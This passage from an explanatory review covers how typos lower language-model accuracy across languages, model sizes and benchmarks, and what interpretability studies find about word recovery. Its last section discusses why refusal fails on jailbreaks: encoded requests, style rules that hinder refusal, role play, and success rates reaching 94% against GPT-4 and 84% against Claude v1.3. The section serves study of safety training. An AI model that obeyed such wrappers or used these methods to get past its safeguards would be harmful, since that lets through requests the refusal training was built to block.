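| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | -0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues infer that models handle typos best in languages that have plenty of training data and use the Latin alphabet. The averages mostly fit this, with many exceptions. They describe English as consistently among the most robust languages, but in the Qwen family, scores fell less in four of the other seven languages than in English. Gemma's score didn't fall in Greek, which has its own alphabet, but fell 11.9% in Russian, which has far more text online. OLMo trained mainly on English, but its score fell less in Bengali than in German. Its clean score in Bengali was only 20.3, which left little room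 for a drop.

Typos also differ between languages, because writing systems differ in how keystrokes become text. A Japanese typist usually enters a word's sound in Roman letters, and a program called an input method editor converts it to Japanese characters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) gives the example of "sanka", which becomes 参加 (participation). If the typist swaps the last two letters, "sanak" becomes 三亜k, which is meaningless. The same slip in English would leave most of the word intact.

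One study tested eleven models with between 0.5 and 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions, altering about 10% of the eligible characters or words in each question. The models' average accuracy fell from 60.9% on clean questions to 56.2% with swapped keystrokes and 54.2% with replaced ones. On the commonsense questions, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 73.8% and 73.0%, respectively.

Three other kinds of error barely reduced accuracy. It was 60.5% when the researchers replaced words with others that sound the same, 60.9% when the input method had partly converted English words to Japanese, and 61.0% when letters and digits took their wider Japanese forms. In one question, "currently" had become "original sin", which has the same pronunciation in Japanese, and a model still answered correctly. However, the program can introduce these errors only in questions with suitable text.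 For example, it needs English words to convert, and everyday Japanese questions often contain none. If many questions stayed unaltered, the small losses are weak evidence of how well models handle such errors.

The replaced keystrokes were probably harsher than real typos. The researchers replaced vowels with random vowels and consonants with random consonants, regardless of where the keys were on the keyboard. A person would also often notice 三亜k on the screen and retype it.

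Korean has a similar complication, because its letters, called jamo, combine into syllable blocks. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in single letters consistently reduced accuracy more than missing spaces did in two fairly large models, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B.

### Model size and instruction tuning

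Larger models answer more questions correctly, with or without typos. Whether they are also more robust depends on whether the loss is measured relative to the original score or in points. The next table gives the relative drops from Zhao and colleagues at a typo rate of 10%, averaged over all tasks and languages. The drops in points, calculated from the published scores, are in brackets.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
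|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.9% (2.4) | 5.7% (2.9) | 3.7% (2.3) |
| OLMo | 9.5% (1.7) | 7.9% (2.5) | 4.3% (1.7) |
| Qwen | 5.7% (1.7) | 8.2% (4.0) | 5.7% (2.9) |

"Small" models here have 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and "large" models have 8 to 13 billion. Zhao and colleagues see mild gains in robustness with size, especially for Gemma and OLMo. The largest Gemma model's relative drop was little more than a third of the smallest's, but both lost nearly the same number of points. The relative drops differ mainly because the largest model scored about 61 without typos, while the smallest scored about 24.

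Points lost and share of score lost are both imperfect measures of robustness on multiple-choice questions, because a weak model gets many of its points by guessing, and typos don't reduce those. In Mibayashi and Ohshima's tests of two Japanese models, replacing keystrokes lowered the accuracy of Sarashina 0.5B from 35.2% to 33.1% and that of the larger Sarashina 3B from 69.8% to 63.8%. The larger model lost more points (6.0 against 2.1) and a larger share of its score (8.6% against 6.0%). But guessing among four options gives 25%, and the small model lost 21% of its margin above that level, while the larger model lost 13%. By that measure, the larger model is more robust.

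In *LANTERN* (2026), a study of noisy prompts, typos steadily lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. There was no clear trend on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, where a few models improved slightly. The study's explanation is that the complexity of the questions overshadows the effect of typos. Guessing may be a simpler explanation, because small models don't score much better than chance on GPQA and typos therefore can't lower their accuracy much. The study also found that robustness didn't reliably increase with model size.

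Zhao and colleagues found that instruction tuning similarly raised scores on clean prompts but didn't improve robustness. At typo rates of 10% and 40%, the tuned models often lost at least as many points as their base versions. On MGSM, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33% at a typo rate of 40%. The researchers suggest that current tuning focuses on clean prompts and may leave models underprepared for messy ones. This is consistent with instruction data containing few typos, but they didn't test that explanation by varying the data. They also compared losses in points, so a tuned model with a higher clean score could lose more points.

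### Realistic, random and chosen typos

Zhao and colleagues compared three sources of typos on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B in English, German, French and Hindi. The typos came from MulTypo, from the program that ignores the keyboard layout, and from WikiTypos, a collection of corrections from Wikipedia's edit history. The table gives the model's scores on mathematics and reading comprehension.

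| Source of typos | MGSM at 10% | at 40% | at 70% | Belebele at 10% | at 40% | at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores layout | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 | 74.8 | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| WikiTypos | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 | 73.1 | 63.6 | 52.7 |
| MulTypo | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 |

On MGSM at a typo rate of 40%, the model solved 42.7% of problems with MulTypo's typos and 26.0% with typos that ignored keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues think models handle realistic typos better because similar ones appeared in their pretraining data.

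The Wikipedia errors don't fit this explanation well. People made them, yet on MGSM they lowered accuracy more than MulTypo's simulated typos at every typo rate, and at 70% they were nearly as harmful as the typos that ignore keyboard layout. The researchers write that MulTypo's effect generally lies between those of the other two sources, but at 70% it was the mildest on all five tasks. WikiTypos also includes some changes that replace a word with one of a different meaning, so it is an imperfect sample of typing errors.

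Other differences between the sources could matter as much as familiarity. MulTypo never changes a word's first letter, which probably helps a model recognise the word, and it leaves numbers unchanged. If either of the other sources altered numbers or number words, the mathematics scores would fall most, and the widest gaps in the experiment are on MGSM, the mathematics benchmark. On XNLI at a typo rate of 40%, accuracy was 48.8% with the layout-blind typos and 49.3% with MulTypo. A fair test of familiarity would put the typos in the same words and positions, and vary only how common each misspelling is in the training text.

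The typos in these experiments are random. In 2024, Gan and colleagues studied typos chosen by an adversary. Their method uses a model's gradients to find the words that most influence its output, tries a batch of ordinary typos in those words, and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." It then repeats the search on the altered question.

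On GSM8K, the English test from which MGSM derives, one edit chosen by the search lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 43.7% to 38.6%, and eight lowered it to 19.2%. Four chosen edits lowered it to 27.1%, compared with 39.2% after four random edits. Gemma-7B's accuracy was about the same after four random edits (40.3%, from 39.9%) but fell to 29.8% after four chosen ones. Nearly half of the edited words were nouns, and in the mathematics problems the search often picked words such as "many", "each" and "total".

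The chosen typos also lowered the accuracy of models that weren't used to find them. Vicuna-33B scored 38.2% on the clean problems, 37.4% with four random edits and 26.4% with four edits chosen to mislead Mistral-7B. After eight transferred edits, GPT-4 fell from 88% to 81%, a smaller drop than ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which fell from 72% to 58%. This shows that GPT-4 resists typos chosen for a much weaker model. Gan and colleagues go too far in taking it as a sign of human-level comprehension, because they had no access to GPT-4's gradients and couldn't search for the typos that would lower its accuracy most. All of these models are now old, and the experiment is mainly useful for the contrast between random and chosen errors.

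### A test of GPT-5.4

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested a more recent commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They altered one character in 10% of the words, either replacing it with one from a neighbouring key or swapping it with the next character. The tests covered yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), everyday physical knowledge (PIQA), choosing the best continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table gives average accuracy.

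| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 45.9% |

GPT-5.4 lost about nine points to neighbouring-key errors with its reasoning mode off, and nearly fifteen with it on. This is surprising, because a model that works through a problem before answering may have more chances to spot a misspelling. However, the OpenAI models answered only 100 questions from each test. GPT-5.4's two scores on mistyped questions differ by 23 answers out of 400, which is suggestive but needs a larger test. The losses of GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and GPT-4o differ by only about five answers.

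These losses are larger than most that Zhao and colleagues found at the same rate, even though GPT-5.4 is far more capable than the models they tested. One likely reason is that Zhu and colleagues allowed typos in numbers. They examined 237 GSM8K cases in which one of the four open models had answered the clean question correctly. Swapping characters made the answer wrong 77% of the time when the swaps affected a numeral, and 33% of the time when they affected only words.

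Some of these answers are marked wrong even though they correctly solve the altered problem. If a typo changes 15 apples to 51, the right answer changes too, but the model's answer is still marked against the original. The 33% for other words is therefore a better measure of how much typos disrupt these models' reasoning, and it is still high.

The effect of typos also depends on where they occur. Zhu and colleagues took mathematics problems that contained an irrelevant sentence and put typos either in that sentence or in the useful part of the problem. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the typos were in the useful part, but only by 2.5 points, which was not significant, when they were in the irrelevant sentence. The typo rate alone therefore predicts little about whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. A typo in the only word that gives the unit of measurement can make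 the answer wrong, even though the same typo in a greeting may have no effect. Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" also did almost no harm, which suggests that damaged words cause the errors, rather than longer or less polished prompts.

Accuracy fell steadily as the typo rate rose, with no threshold below which typos had no effect. The four open models averaged 68.6% on clean GSM8K problems. Their average fell to 61.9% with neighbouring-key errors in 5% of words, 55.7% with errors in 10%, and 19.1% with errors in 30%.

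The direction of these losses is much more certain than their size. In Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, swapping characters in 10% of words lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.8% to 42.0%. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, with the same model, test and nominal typo rate, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.2%. Some of their experiments used different subsets of questions and prompt templates, which may explain part of the gap, but losses of 1 and 28 points are too far apart to support a single estimate of how much typos lower this model's accuracy.

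GPT-5.4 is the most capable model in any of these studies, and newer models have since overtaken it. It is therefore unclear how much accuracy the strongest models of autumn 2026 lose to typos.

### When typos change the form of the answer

An accuracy score depends on the marking program as well as the model. *Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up*, an online report, describes a case in which the marking produced a misleading result. The experimenters added typos to the programming tasks in BigCodeBench and gave the tasks to several of Anthropic's Claude models. At the highest typo rate, accuracy fell by 9% for Opus, the larger model, and rose by 22% for Haiku, the smaller one.

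Typos improved accuracy only for Haiku on BigCodeBench. Haiku got worse with typos on two other tests, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA Diamond. The experimenters also tried small models from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families, and none of them improved. Haiku's answers became shorter as the typo rate rose, which is evidence against the first guess, that garbled text makes Haiku work harder, as an awkward typeface supposedly does for students.

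The marking program caused this improvement. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code in one answer, and the program marked only the last. With many typos in the prompt, Haiku wrote one block instead of several in about 20% of cases, so the program more often marked the right code. When the experimenters marked every block, the improvement disappeared. Changes to the marking program alone raised Haiku's score from 31% to 53%, far more than most typo effects in other studies.

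The report puts the human typo rate at about 3% and says models are mostly robust up to that point. Its rates appear to count characters rather than words. In its 24-word sample text, a rate of 2% altered two words, 4% altered three, and 16%, the highest rate, altered half. A human rate of 3% would therefore affect roughly one word in ten, about the same as the lowest rate in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

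Typos can also lower a score by changing the form of an answer. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on three language pairs. It put errors in the instruction and left the text to be translated clean, whereas Zhao and colleagues did the opposite. Spelling errors did more harm than clumsy or informal phrasing. They mainly made models follow the instruction less well, for example by adding unwanted text around the translation or writing in the wrong language, and had less effect on the ability to translate. Both problems lower the score on an automatic metric that compares the output with a reference translation, but a person can ignore a stray opening sentence more easily than a bad translation.

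Schmidtová and colleagues also found that switching between four well-written prompts for the same task changed scores more than most realistic errors did. A good prompt with a few typos could therefore score higher than a weaker one without any. Errors lowered scores least for short prompts, probably because these contain little besides the names of the languages and the text to be translated, which the researchers never altered.

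Many requests have no single correct answer, so accuracy tests can't detect how typos change the responses. In the master's thesis *PARSE*, Lacalamita (2026) measured how misspelt prompts changed film recommendations and judgements about privacy from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-7B. Typos made the models recommend more generic films with higher ratings and judge more strictly when sharing personal information is appropriate. Grammatical rewrites had little effect. The altered answers aren't necessarily wrong, but two people who ask for the same thing may get different advice because one types less carefully.

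## How a model recovers a misspelt word, and when it does not

When a typo splits "doctor" into "doct" and "ro", the model's first layers start from the wrong vectors. To still answer correctly, the model has to work out the word in later layers from the pieces and the rest of the sentence.

### Putting the pieces back together

The clearest evidence of how a model recovers a misspelt word comes from correctly spelt words. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took 8,933 English words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as single tokens and fed each one to the model in two pieces. Near the end of the network, they compared the vector at the second piece with the vector for the intact word. The model's top guess for the next token matched its guess after the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of cases where the vectors were most similar, and 24% of the time in the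 fifth where they were least similar.

Whether a model recovers a split word depends on where the word is split. When the model received "advanced" as "ad" and "vanced", it continued with words such as "technology", as it does after the intact word. When it received "advance" and "d", the likely continuations included "raft" and "iet", apparently because the model treated the "d" as the start of a new word, such as "draft" or "diet".

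Busigin and Pinter traced the repair by copying internal values from a successful split into a failed one. For example, the model recovers "poor" from "po" and "or" but largely fails to recover "error" from "err" and "or". Each layer has an attention block, made up of the attention heads, followed by a feed-forward block that processes each position separately. The second layer's attention block passes a signal from the first piece to the last, and feed-forward blocks combine this signal with the last piece. In pairs like "poor" and "error", copying only that attention block's output moved the failed run 53% of the way towards the other word.

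The model had mostly rebuilt two-piece words by the third of its 32 layers, and six-piece words by the seventh. The same two steps occurred in all twelve models tested, although some older designs spread them over more layers. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* that models can also rebuild words from single characters. Blocking attention between a word's characters in early layers reduced both word recovery and task performance, so the rebuilding contributes to correct answers.

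However, "ad" and "vanced" still spell "advanced", while "doct" and "ro" misspell "doctor". Busigin and Pinter's experiments didn't include misspelt words, so they explain how a model joins the pieces of a word but not how it corrects a misspelling.

### Neurons and heads that respond to typos

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that react to misspellings. They gave ten models dictionary definitions and asked for the word, so "a young swan" should produce "cygnet". For each model they kept only the definitions for which it gave the right word, so accuracy on clean text is 100% by design. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the tokens that most influenced the answer, as in "a youneg s5wan".

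One such typo lowered accuracy to 69% in the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, and to 96% in the largest, Qwen2.5 32B. The researchers corrupted up to 16 tokens per definition, which they call unrealistically many. With many typos, accuracy fell in the larger models too, but they stayed more accurate than the smaller ones.

A neuron here is a single value inside a feed-forward block. To find "typo neurons", Tsuji and colleagues measured each neuron's average activation $s_n$ on three versions of the definitions: clean, mistyped, and correctly spelt but split into as many tokens as the mistyped version. They scored each neuron by

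$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

and kept the top 0.5%. The split version matters because a neuron that reacts to any broken-up word gets no credit for reacting to typos.

All the models had many typo neurons in their middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in the first fifth of its layers and few in the last fifth, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had many in the last fifth. Tsuji and colleagues infer that early and late layers correct typos from neighbouring tokens and that middle layers use the wider context. Their inference relies on earlier research into what those layers usually do, because the experiment didn't vary how much context was available.

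They then switched off the typo neurons by setting their outputs to zero. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Model | One typo | Clean text, typo neurons off | One typo, typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 84% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | 96% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69% | 73% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 92% | 84% | 71% |
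| Qwen2.5 32B | 96% | 93% | 85% |

Switching off the typo neurons usually did much more harm than switching off the same number of random neurons, but it also hurt performance on clean text. Gemma 2 2B lost 13 points on mistyped definitions and 16 on clean ones, and six of the ten models lost more on clean text. The name "typo neurons" is therefore slightly misleading. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that these neurons also process grammar and word structure in general.

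The results for attention heads are weaker. When the text contained typos, the heads that changed most spread their attention more widely instead of concentrating on particular tokens. Switching off 22 of these heads in Gemma 2 27B lowered accuracy on clean text to 69%, but switching off 22 random heads lowered it to 35%. In all the Llama models and the two largest Qwen models, switching off either set of heads left accuracy below 20%, too low to reveal anything about typos.

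The method also doesn't distinguish parts of the model that repair typos from parts that typos disrupt. One of the attention heads it identified in Gemma 2 9B normally responds to sentence boundaries, and the researchers think typos interfere with it. Gemma 2 had more active typo neurons between 20% and 40% of the way through the network when it answered a definition correctly despite a typo than when it got one wrong. This is the best hint of where repair happens, but it comes from only 100 examples of each kind.

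### Unfamiliar tokens and lost letters

A typo does two things at once. It gives the model unfamiliar tokens, and it removes or replaces letters that identified the word. Retokenization separates the two by cutting the same characters into different tokens from the model's existing vocabulary, so the text itself doesn't change. If $A$ is accuracy, the loss from typos splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{typo}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{recut}})}_{\text{unfamiliar tokens}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{recut}} - A_{\text{typo}})}_{\text{changed letters}}$$

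This only works if the recut text is broken up about as much as the mistyped text.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, measured how much unfamiliar tokens lower scores on 20 tests. They split the text at random into smaller tokens or cut it into single characters. The table gives the original scores on MMLU and GSM8K and the change in points.

| Model | MMLU | Random cuts | Single characters | GSM8K | Random cuts | Single characters |
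|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7 | -3.7 | -7.3 | 87.3 | -6.1 | -8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | -11.6 | -24.0 | 82.0 | -11.7 | -16.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.5 | -16.3 | -29.1 | 73.9 | -23.1 | -35.8 |

These losses are modest for Qwen, given that the cuts affected the whole question, but large for OLMo. Unfamiliar tokens alone can therefore lower scores sharply, by amounts that vary greatly between models of similar size. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) extends the test to other languages. Its most robust model, Qwen3-8B, lost an average of 11.39% of its score with random cuts and 16.09% with single characters. Scores fell more on questions with short written answers than on multiple-choice ones, the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues found.

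OLMo does worse on recut text even though it can make out the words. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) gave OLMo 2 7B a recut passage from Wikipedia, followed by the same passage in its normal tokens. Seeing the recut copy first lowered the average penalty on the normal version from about 2.5 to 0.06 per token, or from a perplexity of about 12 to 1.06. The model could copy the passage almost perfectly from an arrangement of tokens that was new to it. Answering a question from such text is evidently harder than copying it.

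The same researchers tracked the vector at the last token of each prompt, which avoids the misaligned positions that complicated the GPT-2 comparison. As OLMo's pretraining progressed, recutting moved this vector less and less in the early and middle layers. The model thus learned to tolerate unusual cuts even though its training text was always cut the standard way.

Zheng and colleagues found that models may mistake a correctly spelt word for a misspelling when it is split into unusual tokens. Llama 3.1 8B could repeat such words correctly about nine times out of ten. But when shown one beside a real misspelling and asked which was misspelt, the base model was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%. Guessing would give 50%.

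This confusion has different effects before and after instruction tuning. Base models tended to imitate the misspellings they seemed to detect, and one began its answer "I aam glade tio hear". Instruction-tuned models replied fluently, but when Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model without the markers that separate the user's turn from the reply, the share of common English words in its output fell from 79% to 7%. Instruction tuning also did not reduce the accuracy lost to typos in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

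Unfamiliar tokens can even improve a model's accuracy. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left. Grouping them from the right instead, so that the groups line up with thousands and millions, raised the model's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

### Comparing recut text with typos

Jain and colleagues directly compared typos with recutting the text into different tokens, using OLMo 2 7B and HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. They created many altered versions of each prompt, either by recutting it or by changing one letter in some tokens, and counted how often at least one version produced a working program. Typos did less harm than recutting at every number of attempts. The order was broadly the same on GSM8K. Repeated attempts reveal little on MMLU, because a model that keeps trying among four options soon finds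 the right one.

On HumanEval, typos did less harm than recutting words into different tokens without changing their letters, as if changing the letters had helped. Jain and colleagues suggest that typos lead to more varied attempts because they alter the wording. But typos also caused fewer failures per attempt, which variety alone wouldn't explain. A likelier explanation is that recutting broke up the prompts more. A typo changed one letter in a token, while recutting replaced the token with a random choice among all its possible splits, often into several short pieces. The recut prompts also contained more tokens than the mistyped ones.

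Comparing separate studies doesn't show how much of the damage comes from changed letters rather than changed token boundaries either. Splitting whole GSM8K questions into tokens at random lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 11.7 points. Swapping characters in 10% of words lowered the same model's accuracy by 28 points in one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments and by 1 point in the other. The 28-point drop would suggest that most of the damage comes from changed letters, including changed digits, but the 1-point drop would not. Tsuji and colleagues' split definitions are the right control because they match the mistyped ones in length, but the published accuracy scores cover only clean and mistyped text. Testing accuracy on the split versions would be a simple way to get an answer.

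In 2024, before these studies, Chai and colleagues compared damage to characters with damage to tokens. They scrambled the order of characters within words or the order of tokens, and separately added, deleted and replaced characters or tokens. Scrambling characters turned "the largest number that divides n evenly" into "teh raglets number htat dividse n leenvy". They tested Llama 3 and Mistral models on MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They tested GPT-4 Turbo only on GSM8K and HumanEval.

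Models generally performed better on text with scrambled tokens than on text with scrambled characters. Scrambling tokens leaves each one familiar, so this result fits the idea that unfamiliar tokens themselves reduce performance. Adding, deleting and replacing characters did more harm than scrambling them, even though scrambling tended to split the text into slightly more tokens. This suggests that losing letters does separate harm. The comparison is rough, because the researchers applied scrambling with a probability of 50% and the other errors with a probability of 30%.

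### When context can and can't restore the word

Context sometimes makes up for missing letters. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* describes a question in which deleting the final consonants of syllables left valid-looking Korean forms, so the errors weren't obvious. The model chose the wrong option when it answered directly, but when it reasoned step by step, it picked out the quantities, converted the units and got the right answer. This case is a selected example of recovery, so it shows that recovery is possible but not how often it happens.

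Traditional spelling correctors weigh two things, how well each candidate word fits the context and how likely a typist is to turn it into what was typed:

$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{typed}, \text{context}) \propto P(\text{word} \mid \text{context}) \times P(\text{typed} \mid \text{word})$$

A language model may not calculate this explicitly, but the formula shows what any reader can recover. The numbers below are invented.

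In the sentence "The tream stopped at King Street and six passengers got off", one slip could have produced "tream" from "tram", "team" or "dream". If all three slips are equally likely, only the context can distinguish between these words. If, for example, "tram" has a probability of 0.03 in this context, "team" 0.0005 and "dream" almost none, the probability that "tram" was intended is about 98%. A model that processes text from left to right can't use the helpful words when it reaches "tream", because they come afterwards, but it can combine them with the misspelt word at later positions.

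Suppose a visitor who wants to know about the tram types "When does the team arrive?", hitting "e" instead of the neighbouring "r". "Team" is a common word and probably a single token, so it isn't split into unfamiliar pieces, and nothing in the sentence looks wrong. Say visitors ask about trams ten times as often as teams, and one in 1,000 people who mean "tram" types "team". For every 1,000 visitors who mean "team", 10,000 mean "tram", but only 10 of those type "team". Reading the question as written is therefore right about 99% of the time, but this visitor gets an answer about the team. The model could recover her meaning only with more information, such as an earlier message saying that she was standing at the tram stop.

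## Why refusal fails on jailbreak prompts and misspelt requests

A language model can understand a garbled or encoded harmful request but fail to refuse it, because its safety training covers a much narrower range of text than its pretraining. Many jailbreak prompts exploit this gap. There is much less evidence on whether ordinary typos have the same effect.

### Two explanations from 2023

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for jailbreaks. One is mismatched generalisation, the gap just described. Large models pick up standard computer encodings from the web and learn to follow instructions written in them, but their safety examples probably include few or no encoded requests. The model therefore follows an encoded request like any other instruction. Such requests are a covariate shift relative to the safety training data.

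The other explanation is competing objectives. A chatbot's training rewards it for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing certain requests. These goals usually agree, but a prompt can make them conflict. Suppose a customer asks the bookshop's chatbot how a novel ends and adds harmless-looking style rules that a polite refusal would break. The chatbot must then break either those rules or the shop's rule about endings. If its reply starts like an answer, pretraining makes it more likely to finish the answer, because ordinary text seldom turns into a refusal halfway through.

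Wei and colleagues trace this conflict to the training objective itself. Their example is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which GPT-4 builds. Its later training maximised, in simplified form,

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}[\log \pi(x)]$$

Here $r(x, y)$ is a score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and it is high for a warranted refusal. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model $\pi$ moves away from the model $\pi_0$ it started from. The third term rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text well, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weights. The objective trades safety against staying close to the original model. Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone won't remove this trade-off, because a larger model trained with the same objective also faces it.

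They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all now obsolete. Their 32 harmful requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, so the developers had already worked on refusing requests like these. The researchers sent each request unchanged and with various wrappers, and labelled every response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. They didn't grade how good the answers were. The table gives the share of requests that each of two models answered.

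| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Encoded, with an encoded reply | 34% | 38% |
| With rules on wording that hinder refusal | 25% | 16% |
| With the same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Best combination of methods | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 methods works | 100% | 100% |

On a second set of 317 requests written by GPT-4, the best combinations worked 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 89% on Claude.

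The reversed rules are a useful control because they made the prompt about as long and odd as the original rules did. GPT-4 answered eight of the 32 requests with the original rules and none with the reversed ones, so what the rules required mattered more than the presence of extra text. The GPT-3.5 Turbo results also support mismatched generalisation. That model answered only 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its responses were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it, which made it more vulnerable.

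Only mismatched generalisation is clearly a distribution shift. Competing objectives could in principle defeat refusal even on familiar kinds of prompt, such as requests with style rules, which are common in instruction tuning. The conflict between goals doesn't depend on how often such prompts appeared in training.

In practice the two explanations are hard to separate, because harmful requests with peculiar rules attached were probably rare in the safety data too. One of Wei and colleagues' results suggests that the coverage of this data matters for both. They attribute popular role-play jailbreaks to competing objectives. The best known of these worked on GPT-4 for 75% of requests but never on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. If adding examples of a jailbreak to the training data stops it, missing examples were at least part of the problem.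 Claude was still vulnerable to other methods, so the protection didn't extend far beyond role play.

### Safety training in an artificial language

Outsiders can't check what a commercial model's safety data contains. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* by inventing a small language and training a small model on it, so they knew exactly which inputs were new.

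Each input consists of a text and two tasks. The text is a string of symbols from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that expand one symbol into others with fixed probabilities. Each task is a symbol that stands for replacing every symbol in the text according to a fixed one-to-one table. If the text is $T$ and the tasks are $f_1$ and $f_2$, the correct output is $f_2(f_1(T))$. For example, if $f_1$ turns "a" into "b" and $f_2$ turns "b" into "d", the correct output for "a" is "d".

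In English, whether a request is dangerous usually depends on the combination of task and subject. Designing a bicycle is harmless, and so is describing the history of bombs, but designing a bomb isn't. The researchers reproduced this by dividing the branches of the grammar into two groups and making most tasks safe with texts from one group and unsafe with texts from the other. A model that relied only on the task or only on the text would therefore make mistakes.

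The model first learned the grammar and the replacement tables, then learned to follow instructions. Safety training taught it to respond to safe inputs as before and to unsafe ones with a single "null" symbol, meaning refusal. The researchers compared three training methods. The first trains the model only on the preferred responses. Direct preference optimisation raises the probability of the preferred response relative to a worse one. Unlearning trains on the preferred response and also lowers the probability of the unwanted one.

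They then created jailbreak inputs to match the two explanations. For mismatched generalisation, they used task symbols that never appeared in safety training but had the same replacement tables as symbols that did. This is like translating a familiar request into a language absent from the safety data. For competing objectives, they combined a safe task with an unsafe one, or generated a text that drew on both groups of branches.

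Safety training changed the model's weights very little. The important changes were in the feed-forward blocks, and they mostly affected unsafe inputs, which they moved towards the null space of a weight matrix $W$. The null space is the set of vectors $x$ for which $Wx = 0$, so the matrix wipes out anything in it. A toy example with vectors of two numbers shows the effect. Suppose $W$ passes both numbers on unchanged before safety training, and afterwards becomes

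$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A safe input with the vector $(3, 0)$ comes out unchanged. An unsafe input with the vector $(0, 3)$ comes out as $(0, 0)$, which lacks the information needed to carry out the task, so the model can learn to output the null symbol instead. A jailbreak input with the vector $(2.8, 0.4)$ comes out nearly intact as $(2.8, 0)$, and the model carries out the task.

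In the real experiment, the vectors for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters after safety training. The model's output also became less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs. The vectors for jailbreak inputs resembled those for safe inputs, so safety training barely affected them. The researchers also found separate clusters for safe and unsafe requests when they ran similar analyses on Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 500 English instructions.

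This is good evidence that a model can fail to refuse because its internal vectors don't mark the input as unsafe. It is less helpful for telling the two explanations apart, because both kinds of jailbreak input ended up looking safe. For the mixed inputs, this is partly because the researchers made half of the tasks or some of the text safe. Refusal is also much simpler in the artificial language, where it is always the same single symbol, than in a chatbot, which can start to help and then stop, or apologise and then help anyway.

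### Fluent requests that get past refusal

Jailbreaks that use ordinary, fluent questions are harder to explain by distribution shift than those that use encoded requests, which are obviously unusual. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request also refuse natural questions with a related meaning.

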